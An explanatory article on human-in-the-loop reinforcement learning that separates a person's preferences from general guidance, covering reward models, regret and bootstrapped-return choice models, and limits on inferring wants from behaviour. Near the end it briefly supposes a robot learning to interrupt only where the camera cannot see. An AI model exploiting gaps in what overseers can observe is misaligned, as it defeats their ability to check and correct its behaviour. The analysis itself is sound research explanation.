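# Separating a person's preferences from general guidance in human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning

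## What people tell a learning agent, and which part only they know

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn a high numerical score. In human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning, a person gives the agent feedback, advice or corrections during training. People do this for two different reasons. Often nobody has managed to write down a score that captures what the agent should do, so a person has to supply the goal. Often, too, the goal is clear but the agent is slow to reach it, because it has to discover by trial and error things that an onlooker could have told it in a sentence.

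A preference is what a particular person wants from the agent's behaviour, and facts about the world do not determine it. Guidance is information that helps the agent reach a goal without defining the goal, such as how the surroundings respond to its actions, which step of a task has to come before which, or what most adults already know. People tend to give both through the same button or in the same sentence, and researchers have often called them by the same name. But only the person can supply the preference, while the agent could get much of the guidance elsewhere. By driving on a floor, for example, a robot can learn that the floor is slippery but not whether its owner minds interruptions.

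### How an agent learns

A robot carries coffee from the kitchen to the desk of a woman called Ana. The short route runs through the study, where Ana takes her calls. The robot's state at each moment includes its position, which doors are open and how full the cup is. When the robot takes an action, such as rolling forward or turning a handle, the state changes according to the dynamics, which usually involve chance. On a wet floor, rolling forward usually moves the robot to the next tile but sometimes makes it skid. After each step the robot receives a reward, a number that scores the step. Its policy gives the probability that it will choose each action in each state. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes such problems with the standard formal model, a Markov decision process, which consists of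 states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

The return is the sum of the rewards over a stretch of behaviour. The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect from there onwards under a given policy:

V(s) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, starting from state s

Value depends on both the reward and the dynamics. Suppose a delivery has a reward of 10, a spill has a penalty of 20, and there is no discounting. The short way crosses a wet floor where the robot spills the coffee on one trip in ten, so its value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. A dry detour always succeeds but has a delay penalty of 2, so its value is 8 and the robot should take it. If somebody dries the floor and spills fall to one trip in fifty, the value of the short way rises to 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 20 = 9.4. The robot should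 now go the short way, although nobody's preferences have changed. If Ana then takes a call in the study, which the short way passes through, and entering has a penalty of 5, the value of the short way drops to 4.4 and the detour is better again. An onlooker who sees only the route cannot tell whether the robot took the detour because of the floor or because of Ana.

The agent does not need to know the dynamics in advance. Q-learning, one of the standard methods, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return to expect after action a in state s. As Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, set it out, each step moves the estimate a little towards what the agent has just experienced:

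Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α is the size of the correction. Learning without this knowledge takes a lot of experience. Standard deep reinforcement learning, which stores its estimates in a neural network, needs millions of samples. *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020) gives that as a reason for involving a person.

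### Comparisons, ratings, demonstrations, advice, corrections

In a comparison, the person watches two clips of behaviour and picks the better one. In a rating, the person scores a single action or clip, sometimes only as good or bad. In TAMER, a well-known rating framework, the user critiques the agent continually while it acts. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that ratings are attractive because a person can judge the result of an action without knowing the solution to the problem.

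Demonstrations require more from the person, who has to perform the task. The agent then either copies the actions or uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function under which those actions would score best. Bıyık (2022) points out in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* that inverse reinforcement learning assumes people can give near-optimal demonstrations. Many people who know exactly how they like their coffee delivered could not steer a robot arm to do it.

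A person can give action advice by telling the agent what to do next, or correct it after a mistake by telling it what it should have done instead. A correction gives the agent more information than negative feedback does. People can also give advice before training starts. Najar and Chetouani report that the first implemented advice-taking program received its concepts, rules and heuristics for a card game as LISP expressions.

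People can use each of these forms to convey more than one kind of content. Ana can press the "bad" button because the robot has interrupted her, or because she sees it heading for a puddle. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) list "preferences, intentions, and knowledge" as what people convey to an agent through feedback in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

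An agent cannot maximise a pile of comparisons. The usual remedy is a reward model, a learned function that estimates reward from human feedback, and the usual way to fit one is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired contests. Write R(A) for the return that the reward model assigns to clip A. The probability that the person picks A over B is then

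P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

The probability of picking a clip depends only on the difference between the two clips' returns. If the returns are equal, each clip has an even chance. The better clip is picked with a probability of about 0.73 if its return is higher by 1, and about 0.95 if it is higher by 3. The formula allows for people sometimes picking the worse clip, and doing so more often when the returns are close.

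Suppose the model for Ana's robot subtracts 1 per minute of travel and adds an unknown amount w for entering the study during a call. Clip A cuts through the study in one minute, and clip B goes around it in three. Training starts at w = 0, where the returns are −1 and −3 and the model gives Ana only a 12 per cent chance of picking B. She picks B, so training adjusts w to make her answer more probable. At w = −4, the returns are −5 and −3, and the chance of B has risen to 88 per cent. The usual measure of misfit, minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the given answer, falls from 2.13 to 0.13. With only this one answer, w would keep falling forever. If Ana instead sees ten such pairs and picks B in eight of them, the best fit makes the chance of B exactly 0.8. This requires B's return to exceed A's by ln 4 ≈ 1.39, which puts w at about −3.39.

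A real reward model is a neural network with many weights, none of which is labelled "study". Once the model is fitted, the agent trains on its output as though it were the reward. Metz and colleagues describe this output as an estimate of a true reward function that the algorithm cannot access. They add in a footnote that a true reward function may not exist where the judgement is subjective and possibly inconsistent, as in matters of taste.

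The formula also assumes that Ana's answer depends only on the rewards inside the two clips. Some later work replaces the returns with regret, which measures how far each clip falls short of optimal behaviour and depends on the dynamics as well as the reward.

### The coffee robot and a working test

During training Ana might tell the robot four things:

- Wet floors are slippery. (Dynamics.)
- You have to open the door before you can go through it. (Task structure.)
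- Don't spill hot coffee on people. (Common sense.)
- Stay out of the study while I'm on a call, even if the coffee comes later. (Preference.)

To sort them, one can ask whether another person who knew the same facts would give a different answer. Suppose Tomas lives in the same house and knows it as well as Ana does. He will agree with her about the floor and the door, but he may disagree about the study, because he keeps his microphone off, likes his coffee hot, and would rather the robot came straight in. No further fact about the house would settle their disagreement, so the rule about the study is a preference, and the robot has to get it from Ana.

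The condition about knowing the same facts matters because people sometimes give guidance based on false beliefs. Ana may tell the robot to avoid the hall because she believes the floor is still wet, when it dried an hour ago. Neither she nor anyone else would say this if they knew the floor was dry, so her instruction is mistaken guidance. Dagenais and David (2024), in *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, built a method for such cases on the ground that human insights are often "mere opinions and educated guesses". Gong (2022) describes the same problem in people who evaluate an agent. A person with a biased belief about the dynamics of a domain expects the wrong behaviour, and so misjudges an agent that is behaving optimally. Better information corrects errors of this kind, but it doesn't change a preference, because there is no error to correct.

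Facts about Ana are also distinct from her preferences. Her calendar could show whether she is on a call, but what the robot should do when she is on one is a preference.

The rule about hot coffee is harder to place because it combines a fact, that hot coffee scalds, with a norm, that one ought not to scald people. Tomas, Ana and practically everyone else would give the same answer, so the test puts the rule with guidance. By the definition, however, the norm is a preference that nearly everybody holds, since a robot that accepted a few burns to work faster would be pursuing a different goal, however good its knowledge of floors and doors. The test is more practical than the definition because it shows whether anyone has to ask Ana in particular. A robot could take such a norm from elsewhere. According to *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024), language models often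 have sensible priors over "typical" human preferences. But some preferences are more widely shared than others. Hardly anyone wants to be scalded, most people would probably like a knock before the robot comes in, and how full someone wants the cup is hard to guess. A robot should therefore treat a shared norm as a default, which Ana can overrule.

### Who has drawn the line

Najar and Chetouani trace research on advice to 1959, when the computer scientist John McCarthy described an "Advice Taker", a program that would learn by being told. They find no agreed meaning for "advice". They quote an early definition that covers "concept definitions, behavioral constraints, and performance heuristics", and a behavioural constraint could be either Ana's rule about calls or a warning about the floor. Their own scheme distinguishes guidance, which informs the agent about future actions, from feedback,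 which informs it about past ones. The 2021 survey by Zhang and colleagues uses "human guidance" more broadly, for five kinds of input that include preferences, so readers have to check what each author means by "guidance".

The split by timing owes a lot to Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal of the MIT Media Laboratory, who had people train a simulated robot called Sophie. Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) concluded that trainers should be able to give an agent both guidance and feedback. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) presents the evidence. Eighteen participants taught Sophie, which learned by Q-learning, to bake a cake in a video-game kitchen with about 10,000 states. They could send Sophie only a number between −1 and 1, and could click on an object to show what the message was about. The instructions called these messages feedback and told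 participants that they could not tell Sophie what to do.

People still tried to use rewards to tell Sophie what to do next. For eight of the eighteen trainers, fewer than half of the rewards attached to an object concerned the object Sophie had last used. Fifteen rewarded an empty bowl or tray on the shelf while Sophie was facing it. Leaving an empty bowl or tray there is not a step in baking a cake, so the reward can only have meant something like "pick that up next". In interviews, many said they had clicked on objects to show Sophie which one to use next. However, the algorithm treated every reward as a score for the whole current state and ignored which object the person had clicked. Many people noticed that clicking on objects had no effect and stopped doing it.

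People may have given some of this guidance because the interface let them click on objects. The study is still good evidence that people will put guidance into a channel that the algorithm treats as reward. It is weaker evidence about preferences, because the experimenters fixed the goal and paid participants according to how much of the cake Sophie could bake alone, which left no room for a trainer's own wishes. Under the test, "pick up the bowl" is task structure, since anyone who knew the kitchen would have said it. On average, 69.8 per cent of the rewards were positive, and most trainers already gave mostly positive rewards in the first quarter of the session, before Sophie had done much to deserve them. Thomaz and colleagues suspect that people were encouraging her. Encouragement is neither a preference nor guidance, but the algorithm treated it as reward too.

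A second line of work, from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, also considers personal preferences. Guan and colleagues built EXPAND, a system in which a trainer marks an action good or bad and points out the objects in the image that matter for the decision. Its stated purpose is efficiency, but they add that it could be "equally useful" for aligning an agent with human preferences when the reward is missing or incomplete. In the slides for their talk, they give two examples. A passenger wants a robot taxi to slow down while he drinks his coffee, and a user does not want the robot vacuum to clean the room during an online meeting. Both are preferences like Ana's. The experiments, however, covered a taxi puzzle and four Atari games, where the score determines which actions are good.

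*Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2021) argues that people should be able to advise an agent in words and other symbols. This advice might include further constraints, "previously unspecified preferences" and causal dependencies. The list includes both kinds of content, and the paper does not say that an agent should handle them differently. Its case for symbols is strong when a person knows what to say. Ana can say "Not the study during calls" in a few seconds, while getting the same rule across by comparing clips could take her most of an afternoon.

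*Advice Conformance Verification by Reinforcement Learning agents for Human-in-the-Loop* (Verma, Kharkwal and Kambhampati, 2022), the group's next step, shows what can happen when a person's preferences are not separated from general guidance. It defines advice as help for the agent in achieving the task that the environment's reward specifies. The authors trained a simulated humanoid whose reward favours walking, and gave it advice from a person who preferred it to stand upright. The learning algorithm could adjust how much weight the advice had in each state. It reached nearly the best possible score, but its final combined reward ranked bent postures above straight ones. The authors call the preference for an upright posture "bad advice", though they grant that it may be valid in the person's own mind.

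Another person who knows the same physics may not care how the figure stands, so the wish was a preference. It is "bad" only if the environment's reward is the whole goal. Verma and colleagues see a different danger, that the good score could lead the person to believe the agent had followed the advice. They propose showing the person two tree diagrams, one of the person's ranking of postures and one of the agent's. In a user study, all 20 participants saw that the trees expressed different preferences, and 85 per cent could tell that the agent's tree favoured bent postures. The diagrams let the person find out that the agent refused the advice, but the figure still stoops.

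*A Dual Representation Framework for Robot Learning with Human Guidance*, presented at the 2022 Conference on Robot Learning, states the split most explicitly. Ruohan Zhang (a co-author of EXPAND), Bansal and colleagues at Stanford give two reasons for wanting human input. Evaluative feedback can serve as "domain knowledge to speed up learning", and "humans can define the learning objectives for robots". These reasons nearly match the distinction between guidance and preference. The researchers build one algorithm for each purpose, using ratings to speed up learning and comparisons to define objectives.

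This classifies what an input conveys by its form, but a rating can express Ana's dislike of interruptions, and a comparison can express her belief about the floor. Their rating algorithm also trains the policy to maximise a weighted sum of the expected environment return and the predicted human rating, so an input described as domain knowledge becomes part of what the agent maximises. The 2022 wording has not become standard either. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, interpret human interventions on a robot as relative preferences over behaviour, and call this "Online Human Preference as Guidance" in the paper's full title.

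### Human answers are scarce

The confusion matters because people can't answer questions all day. Zhang and colleagues call human guidance "a scarce and valuable resource", and *Relative Behavioral Attributes* (Guan, 2023) calls learning from human feedback powerful but expensive. How scarce guidance is depends on the task. With an interface that highlighted the objects in a game automatically, Guan and colleagues collected over 2,000 ratings with explanations in half an hour, more than one a second. People don't work that fast with a physical robot. When Zhang and colleagues had people train a real arm to drop a ball into a hoop, the version that asked for a rating at half of all steps did badly, and they suggest that people got tired and made mistakes.

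Their own algorithm requests ratings less often. It describes each state by a short list of yes-or-no relations, such as whether the robot is holding the ball, and groups states that share a description. It then requests ratings mainly in groups where it has predicted them badly or received few. On three simulated tasks, it matched an agent that received a rating at every step while using 6.2, 1.6 and 8.4 per cent as many ratings. On the real ball task, with six human trainers, it beat every alternative while using 17 per cent as many.

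These are large savings, but in the simulated tasks a simulated teacher answered the questions, not a person. This teacher was a program that had already learned the task and marked an action good if its expected return was close enough to that of the best action. The known reward and the dynamics determined every answer, so by the working test all of it was guidance. Nothing in those experiments resembled Ana's rule about the study, for which there is no such program to consult. If Ana will answer twenty questions before she loses patience, and fifteen of them concern wet floors and closed doors, she has five left for everything that only she can tell the robot.

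## How one comparison mixes wants with beliefs

Ana watches two short clips of the coffee robot. In one it sets off down the hall towards her desk, and in the other it turns back towards the kitchen. Both clips end before the robot could deliver any coffee. She picks the hall clip, presumably because she expects the robot to go on and bring her coffee, and that expectation depends on what she believes about the hall. If she thought the hall was flooded, she might pick the other clip, even though she would want her coffee just as much.

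An algorithm that learns from Ana's answer therefore has to assume something about how she reached it. The Bradley-Terry formula accepts any score for a clip. The three candidate scores differ in how much Ana's beliefs can affect them.

### Counting only what happens in the clip

Most work on learning from comparisons uses the partial return, which is the sum of the rewards inside the clip. For a clip of T steps:

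partial return = r₀ + r₁ + … + r_(T−1)

This sum leaves out whatever happens after the clip ends, so beliefs about the dynamics don't affect it. If people compared clips this way, every answer would reflect only reward.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, think that people do not compare clips by partial return, the sum of the rewards in each clip. In their simplest example, an agent in a grid gets a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and the other two steps away from it. Both partial returns are −2, so the partial-return model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time, although hardly anyone would be indifferent between them.

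In another of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but stops just before the crash, so it contains no penalty. In the other clip, a car escapes the wall with a scrape, which has a small penalty. The partial return wrongly favours the first clip, in which the car is about to crash.

### Measuring the distance from optimal behaviour

Knox and colleagues propose scoring clips by regret instead. When actions have certain outcomes, the formula is

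regret = V\*(s₀) − (partial return + V\*(s_T))

where V\*(s₀) and V\*(s_T) are the values of the clip's first and last states under optimal behaviour. In the grid, the value of a square is minus the number of steps to the goal. Suppose both clips start five steps away. The clip that heads for the goal ends three steps away, and its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The clip that heads in the opposite direction ends seven steps away, and its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Each wrong step adds 2, one for the step itself and one for walking back. The model puts negated regret into the Bradley-Terry formula, so the chance of choosing the better clip is 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or about 98 per cent.

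When outcomes are partly random, bad luck would increase this version of regret. Knox and colleagues therefore use a more general version, which sums V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) over the steps of the clip. Q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a and behaving optimally afterwards, so each term is a negated advantage. Buying a lottery ticket then has the same regret whether the ticket wins or loses, while the partial return is higher if it wins.

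V\* and Q\* depend on both the reward and the dynamics, so a person's comparison reflects her beliefs about the dynamics as well as her preferences. The model assumes that those beliefs are correct and that she can recognise optimal behaviour. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions will be less accurate where people have less expertise.

There is also a mathematical argument for regret. If people answered an unlimited number of queries according to regret, their answers would determine a reward function with the same optimal behaviour as the true one. Answers based on partial return don't guarantee this. Suppose 2 is added to every reward in the grid, so that each step earns +1. Clips of equal length all gain the same amount, so the partial-return model predicts the same answers as before, yet an agent trained on the new reward would wander forever to avoid reaching the goal.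 The same problem arises with a gamble that has equal chances of winning a prize or losing 10, when the safe option is worth 0. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize is above 10, but someone who always picks the higher partial return will rank winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11.

### Adding the person's own forecast

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, agree that people look past the end of a clip, but they drop the assumption that people see correctly. Their score is

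bootstrapped return = partial return + V(s_T)

V(s_T) is the person's own estimate of the return from the clip's last state onward, and it may be badly wrong. If the person's beliefs are correct, the two clips in Knox and colleagues' grid score −2 − 3 = −5 and −2 − 7 = −9. The difference is again 4, so this model also predicts about 98 per cent. Its predictions differ from those of the regret model when the person is mistaken.

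In Marklund and Van Roy's example, a robot has to reach a treasure quickly. Clip A goes left and incurs a penalty of 1, while clip B goes the other way and incurs a penalty of 2. Someone who believes that the left edge is a dead end will prefer B. Someone who believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, will prefer A. Both people want the treasure. Suppose the grid does not wrap around and the algorithm's model reflects this, but the person comparing the clips believes that it does. An algorithm that assumes people choose by regret can explain the choice of A only by inferring a large reward at the left edge. An algorithm that assumes they choose by bootstrapped return can instead give the left edge a high V and leave the reward at the treasure.

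| Score | Where beliefs about dynamics enter | What the algorithm assumes about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Nowhere | She ignores everything after the clip |
| Regret | In V\* and Q\* | Her beliefs are correct and she recognises optimal behaviour |
| Bootstrapped return | In V(s_T) only | Her forecast depends only on the last state |

V mixes beliefs with wants, since a forecast of return depends on both. The algorithm can discard V after training because the learned reward r represents the wants. It can distinguish r from V because reward counts at every step of a clip, while the forecast counts only once, at the end. If two clips end in the same state, the forecasts cancel, so any consistent preference between them must come from the rewards.

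Marklund and Van Roy prove that the separation works under two axioms. First, some reward function captures what the person wants from whole futures. Second, she prefers one clip to another exactly when she would prefer the future she imagines coming after it. She may imagine that future using any dynamics and any policy, as long as the starting point makes no difference in the very long run. Under these conditions, some pair of r and V reproduces all her comparisons, and r expresses her goals in every such pair.

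They tested the method with two simulated people on a 5 × 5 grid. Both wanted the robot to reach the top right corner and stay there, but one believed the robot could pass through the outer wall and come out on the opposite side. Their answers differed, but the algorithm recovered the same reward from both. With three-step clips that ended in different places, it needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. At ten seconds per answer, that would take Ana over forty hours, even for a grid this small. Learning was slower still when the forecasts were large relative to the rewards, and faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same state. So someone who wants to find out whether Ana minds the robot passing through the study can learn faster by showing her two clips that both end at her desk.

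An algorithm that assumes people compare clips by bootstrapped return can also learn the right reward when they in fact ignore what comes after the clip, because it can set V to zero everywhere. An algorithm that assumes the partial return can learn the wrong reward from people who look ahead. Suppose one action has reward 0 and leads to a state that the person values at 1, and another has reward 0.5 and leads to a state that she values at −1. She will tend to pick the clip with the first action, since its reward and next state's value add up to 1, compared with −0.5 for the second. If such pairs are common enough in the data, the algorithm mistakes value for reward and concludes that the first action has the higher reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) starts from nearly the same model of choice to study the harm that this mistake can cause.

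None of the three models recovers a person's goals, even with unlimited data, if she judges clips by the quality of the decisions in them and has false beliefs about the dynamics. Her approval of a step depends partly on what she wrongly expects it to lead to, and repeated approvals give the algorithm no reason to attribute them to that expectation rather than to her goals.

### Fifty people and a delivery van

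Knox and colleagues checked their model against real answers. They built a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid in which a van gains 50 points for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. Either one ends the game. The van loses 1 point for each step on ordinary road and 2 for each step on brick. A coin adds 1 point and a roadblock subtracts 1. The designers wanted bad driving to be easy to spot but the best route to be hard to work out from most squares. This made the test harder for the regret model, which assumes that people can tell optimal clips from the rest.

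Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk learned the rules by driving the van, with the rewards presented as dollars, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed people who did badly on a comprehension test and anyone who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. That left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

Random guessing gives an average log loss of 0.69, where lower is better. The partial-return model scored 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. This means that random guessing, the partial-return model and the regret model typically gave the answers people chose probabilities of about 50, 54 and 57 per cent. The regret model describes people better than the partial-return model does, but neither predicts individual answers with much confidence.

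A separate check supports the idea that people look beyond the clip. Knox and colleagues found that even among pairs whose partial returns differed by the same amount, the values of the start and end states were correlated with people's answers (rank correlations of at least about 0.3). The regret model also did better with few comparisons. Agents trained on either model's reward drove nearly optimally with about 180 comparisons or more, but with about 18 to 90, those trained with the regret model did so more often. The researchers collected part of the data solely to improve the partial-return model's performance, and without that part it did worse than random driving.

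The study provides less evidence about false beliefs. The experimenters chose the reward, taught everybody that reward and the rules of the grid, and calculated regret from the true dynamics. The data therefore show how people answer when they know the reward and the dynamics. None of the participants was like Tomas, who wants something different from Ana, and probably few had a mistaken picture of the grid. Marklund and Van Roy tested the bootstrapped return only on simulated people, so its main advantage over regret has not been tested on human answers.

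### Getting people to answer as the algorithm assumes

If people do not compare clips the way an algorithm assumes, one can change the algorithm or try to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, took the latter course, again with the delivery game. They did not try to alter what people wanted, only how people turned it into answers. They tried three interventions:

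- Showing the score. Participants saw each clip's partial return or regret on the screen, with no instruction to use it. This requires the true reward, which in practice nobody has yet, so it only shows whether people can be influenced at all.
- Training. Participants learned to calculate one of the two scores and practised comparing clips by it, with feedback.
- Rewording the question. In place of "Which path do you prefer?", participants read either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", meant to bring out the partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", meant to bring out regret.

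The table shows the share of answers that matched the intended score, first for the control group and then for the intervention group.

| Intervention | People per group | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the score | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Rewording the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

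Showing people the score and training them each had a clear effect, whether the aim was to move them towards the partial return or towards regret. Rewording the question moved people towards the partial return by a statistically significant ten percentage points or so, but had no measurable effect for regret. Regret had less room for improvement, because the control groups in the training and rewording experiments already agreed with it about 69 per cent of the time. People also seem to find regret more sensible. When asked how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 to 7, those trained on regret averaged 6.3 and those trained on the partial return averaged 4.2.

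Some of the effects do not carry over to new settings. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people on the delivery van, then had them compare clips of a spaceship in a different game. Agreement with the partial return rose from 60.0 to 86.3 per cent, but agreement with regret stayed at about 73 per cent. The people trained on regret found it harder to concentrate, and the researchers suspect that the calculation had tired them. In a version of the delivery game with tunnels that lead to random places, no rewording of the question significantly shifted people's answers towards its intended score. The researchers meant one question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", to bring out expected outcomes, but it moved people towards regret.

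The question about immediate outcomes is more useful for separating Ana's preferences from her beliefs, because it tells her to disregard what happens next and so keeps her forecasts out of the answer. Asking about decision-making brings those forecasts in, since judging a decision depends on what she believes will follow. Rewording a question also takes much less effort than running a training course. However, about a third of the answers still disagreed with the partial return after the rewording.

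Answers closer to the partial return do not guarantee a better reward model either. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people to use the partial return, then fitted the partial-return model to their answers. The result was worse than with answers from an untrained control group. They attribute this to the weakness that makes +1 per step look the same as −1 per step. Few of the randomly generated pairs showed one clip reaching the end of the game while the other carried on, and such pairs are needed to determine the constant added to every step's reward. Adding 50 artificial comparisons of this kind improved the results.

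Researchers can also ask people only about their beliefs. *RENEW* (2026) describes a method that learns the dynamics from people by asking which of two imagined clips is more realistic. Suppose the agent in one clip teleports through a wall and arrives early. The same person may prefer that clip if she thinks she is judging success, because the agent reaches the goal faster, but will reject it if she thinks she is judging realism, because walls are solid.

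### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

Every method so far begins with an assumption about how people choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of data makes such an assumption unnecessary.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns what she wants into behaviour, so it includes her reasoning, biases, limited foresight and false beliefs. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. More observation doesn't help, because they already assume the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every state.

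Suppose that Ana fetches her own coffee and always walks around the study when Tomas is on a call there. All of the following explanations fit what she does:

- She dislikes interrupting people, and plans her route sensibly.
- She wants nothing at all, and simply walks that way.
- At each moment she wants to take exactly the step that she takes, and never looks further ahead.
- She hates every step she takes, and at each moment unfailingly picks the one she hates most.

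The last three are absurd, but no observation of Ana's walking rules them out. A robot that tried to serve her on this evidence alone could go badly wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Everitt and colleagues (2017) to show that, whatever the robot does, some reward function that fits Ana's behaviour makes the robot's regret at least half the worst possible.

Preferring the simplest explanation gives little reason to reject the absurd ones, however contrived they seem, although this principle, Occam's razor, rescues many other problems in which the data alone allow any conclusion. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Given the shortest explanation of Ana's behaviour, one short instruction can run its planner on its reward function to produce the behaviour. A few more instructions can then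 build any of the absurd explanations from that behaviour. For example, "She wants exactly what she does" needs only a reward of 1 for the observed action and 0 for any other, plus a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward. So each absurd explanation is at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation of her behaviour.

The same trick works on the sensible explanation. If we reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse it back, Ana's behaviour stays the same and the program grows by only a few symbols, so simplicity is little help in distinguishing what she wants from its exact opposite.

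Armstrong and Mindermann go further and argue that the sensible explanation is much longer than the absurd ones. It would have to specify how strongly each bias acts on each decision, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to settle what counts as a bias, though people from different cultures disagree about this and the same person may change her mind. This part of the argument is a conjecture and is easier to doubt than the rest. The proof shows that the absurd explanations are close in length to the shortest one, but not that the sensible explanation is longer than they are. If wants and reasoning do produce human behaviour, a description in those terms might be the shortest. But even then its reversed version would be only a few symbols longer, and such a small difference is a weak basis for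 trusting a robot. The comparison of lengths also depends on the programming language, although the conclusion holds for any language in which these operations are short.

The theorem applies to comparisons as well as walking, because both are behavior. Someone who wants the opposite of what Ana wants, and always picks the clip she likes less, would answer every query as Ana does. This doesn't contradict Marklund and Van Roy's result, because their second axiom rules such a person out. It requires people to prefer the clip whose imagined future they would prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, meaning they concern what a person wants or what counts as reasoning well, and cannot be learned from observation. They point out that people regularly judge each other's wants and mistakes and often agree, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

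### Inferring beliefs and wants together

The most common assumption is that people choose rationally. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists and machine-learning researchers separately arrived at this assumption and much the same mathematics. Both groups assume that people maximise expected reward given their beliefs about what their actions will lead to, and both find that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

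The assumption is false in detail, but methods that rely on it have had some successes. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied too little to show what a lower one might do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) inferred what Danish car buyers want from their behaviour under the high tax, then calculated how the same people would behave under other taxes. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could make most citizens better off. In the same way, a robot that has learned what Ana wants can choose a new route when the floor dries. Barnes and colleagues (2024) applied inverse reinforcement learning to 110 million trips in Google Maps and improved a global measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. But if a driver avoids a road because she wrongly thinks it is always jammed, anyone who assumes her beliefs are correct will conclude that she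 dislikes the road.

A common way to relax the assumption of perfect rationality is to suppose that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often but not always. This accounts for slips of attention but not for mistakes that people make in the same direction every time, which an algorithm will treat as something they want.

Some researchers have therefore tried to infer people's mistakes along with their wants. Armstrong and Mindermann report that Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman used Bayesian inference to estimate people's preferences together with particular biases, such as planning only a short way ahead. This works for the biases the researchers thought to include. Gong and Zhang (2020) addressed ratings from people with false beliefs about dynamics. They model a rating as a judgement of how far a clip departs from what the rater believes to be optimal.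 According to Marklund and Van Roy's summary, they show that an algorithm may infer the wrong reward if it ignores that this belief could be inaccurate.

Another approach is to learn the planner from data. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a promising first attempt, from a conference submission that was then anonymous. The method starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit someone who errs systematically. A planner is easiest to learn on tasks where the reward is already known, because whatever the reward does not explain must come from beliefs or biases. If Ana were paid to get a cup of coffee to her desk as fast as possible and still took the long way round, she would probably believe that the short way was slower or more slippery. One could then allow for that belief when interpreting her behavior on an ordinary day.

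Marklund and Van Roy point out that comparisons have an advantage over actions here. An action shows only what someone attempted, whereas a clip also shows the person what happened. Ana may not know that the kitchen floor is wet, but when she sees the robot skid and spill the coffee, she can tell that this is not what she wanted. They therefore suggest that separating goals from beliefs may take weaker assumptions with comparisons than with observed behaviour. However, their method assumes that her reward depends on what the clip shows. If the camera misses the study door, she cannot object to an interruption she never saw, and a robot trained on her answers may learn to interrupt only where the camera does not reach.

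## Why advice treated as reward changes the goal, and how to add it safely

A reward function usually both defines what the designer wants and guides a learner that has limited time to find out how to get it. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, used a separate function for each purpose. A fitness function scored an agent's whole lifetime by what the designer cared about. A reward function trained the agent, and the researchers searched for the one that led to the highest fitness.

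Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions on a Q-learning agent that lived for 10,000 steps on a 6 × 6 grid with boxes in two of the corners. A closed box always held food, but the food escaped unless the agent ate it in the step right after opening the box. Fitness was the number of meals. The best reward function gave the agent 0.3 or 0.7 for having just eaten and 0.1 or 0.2 for having just opened a box, although opening a box did not itself count toward fitness. Agents trained on it ate more than agents trained on any reward function that depended on meals alone.

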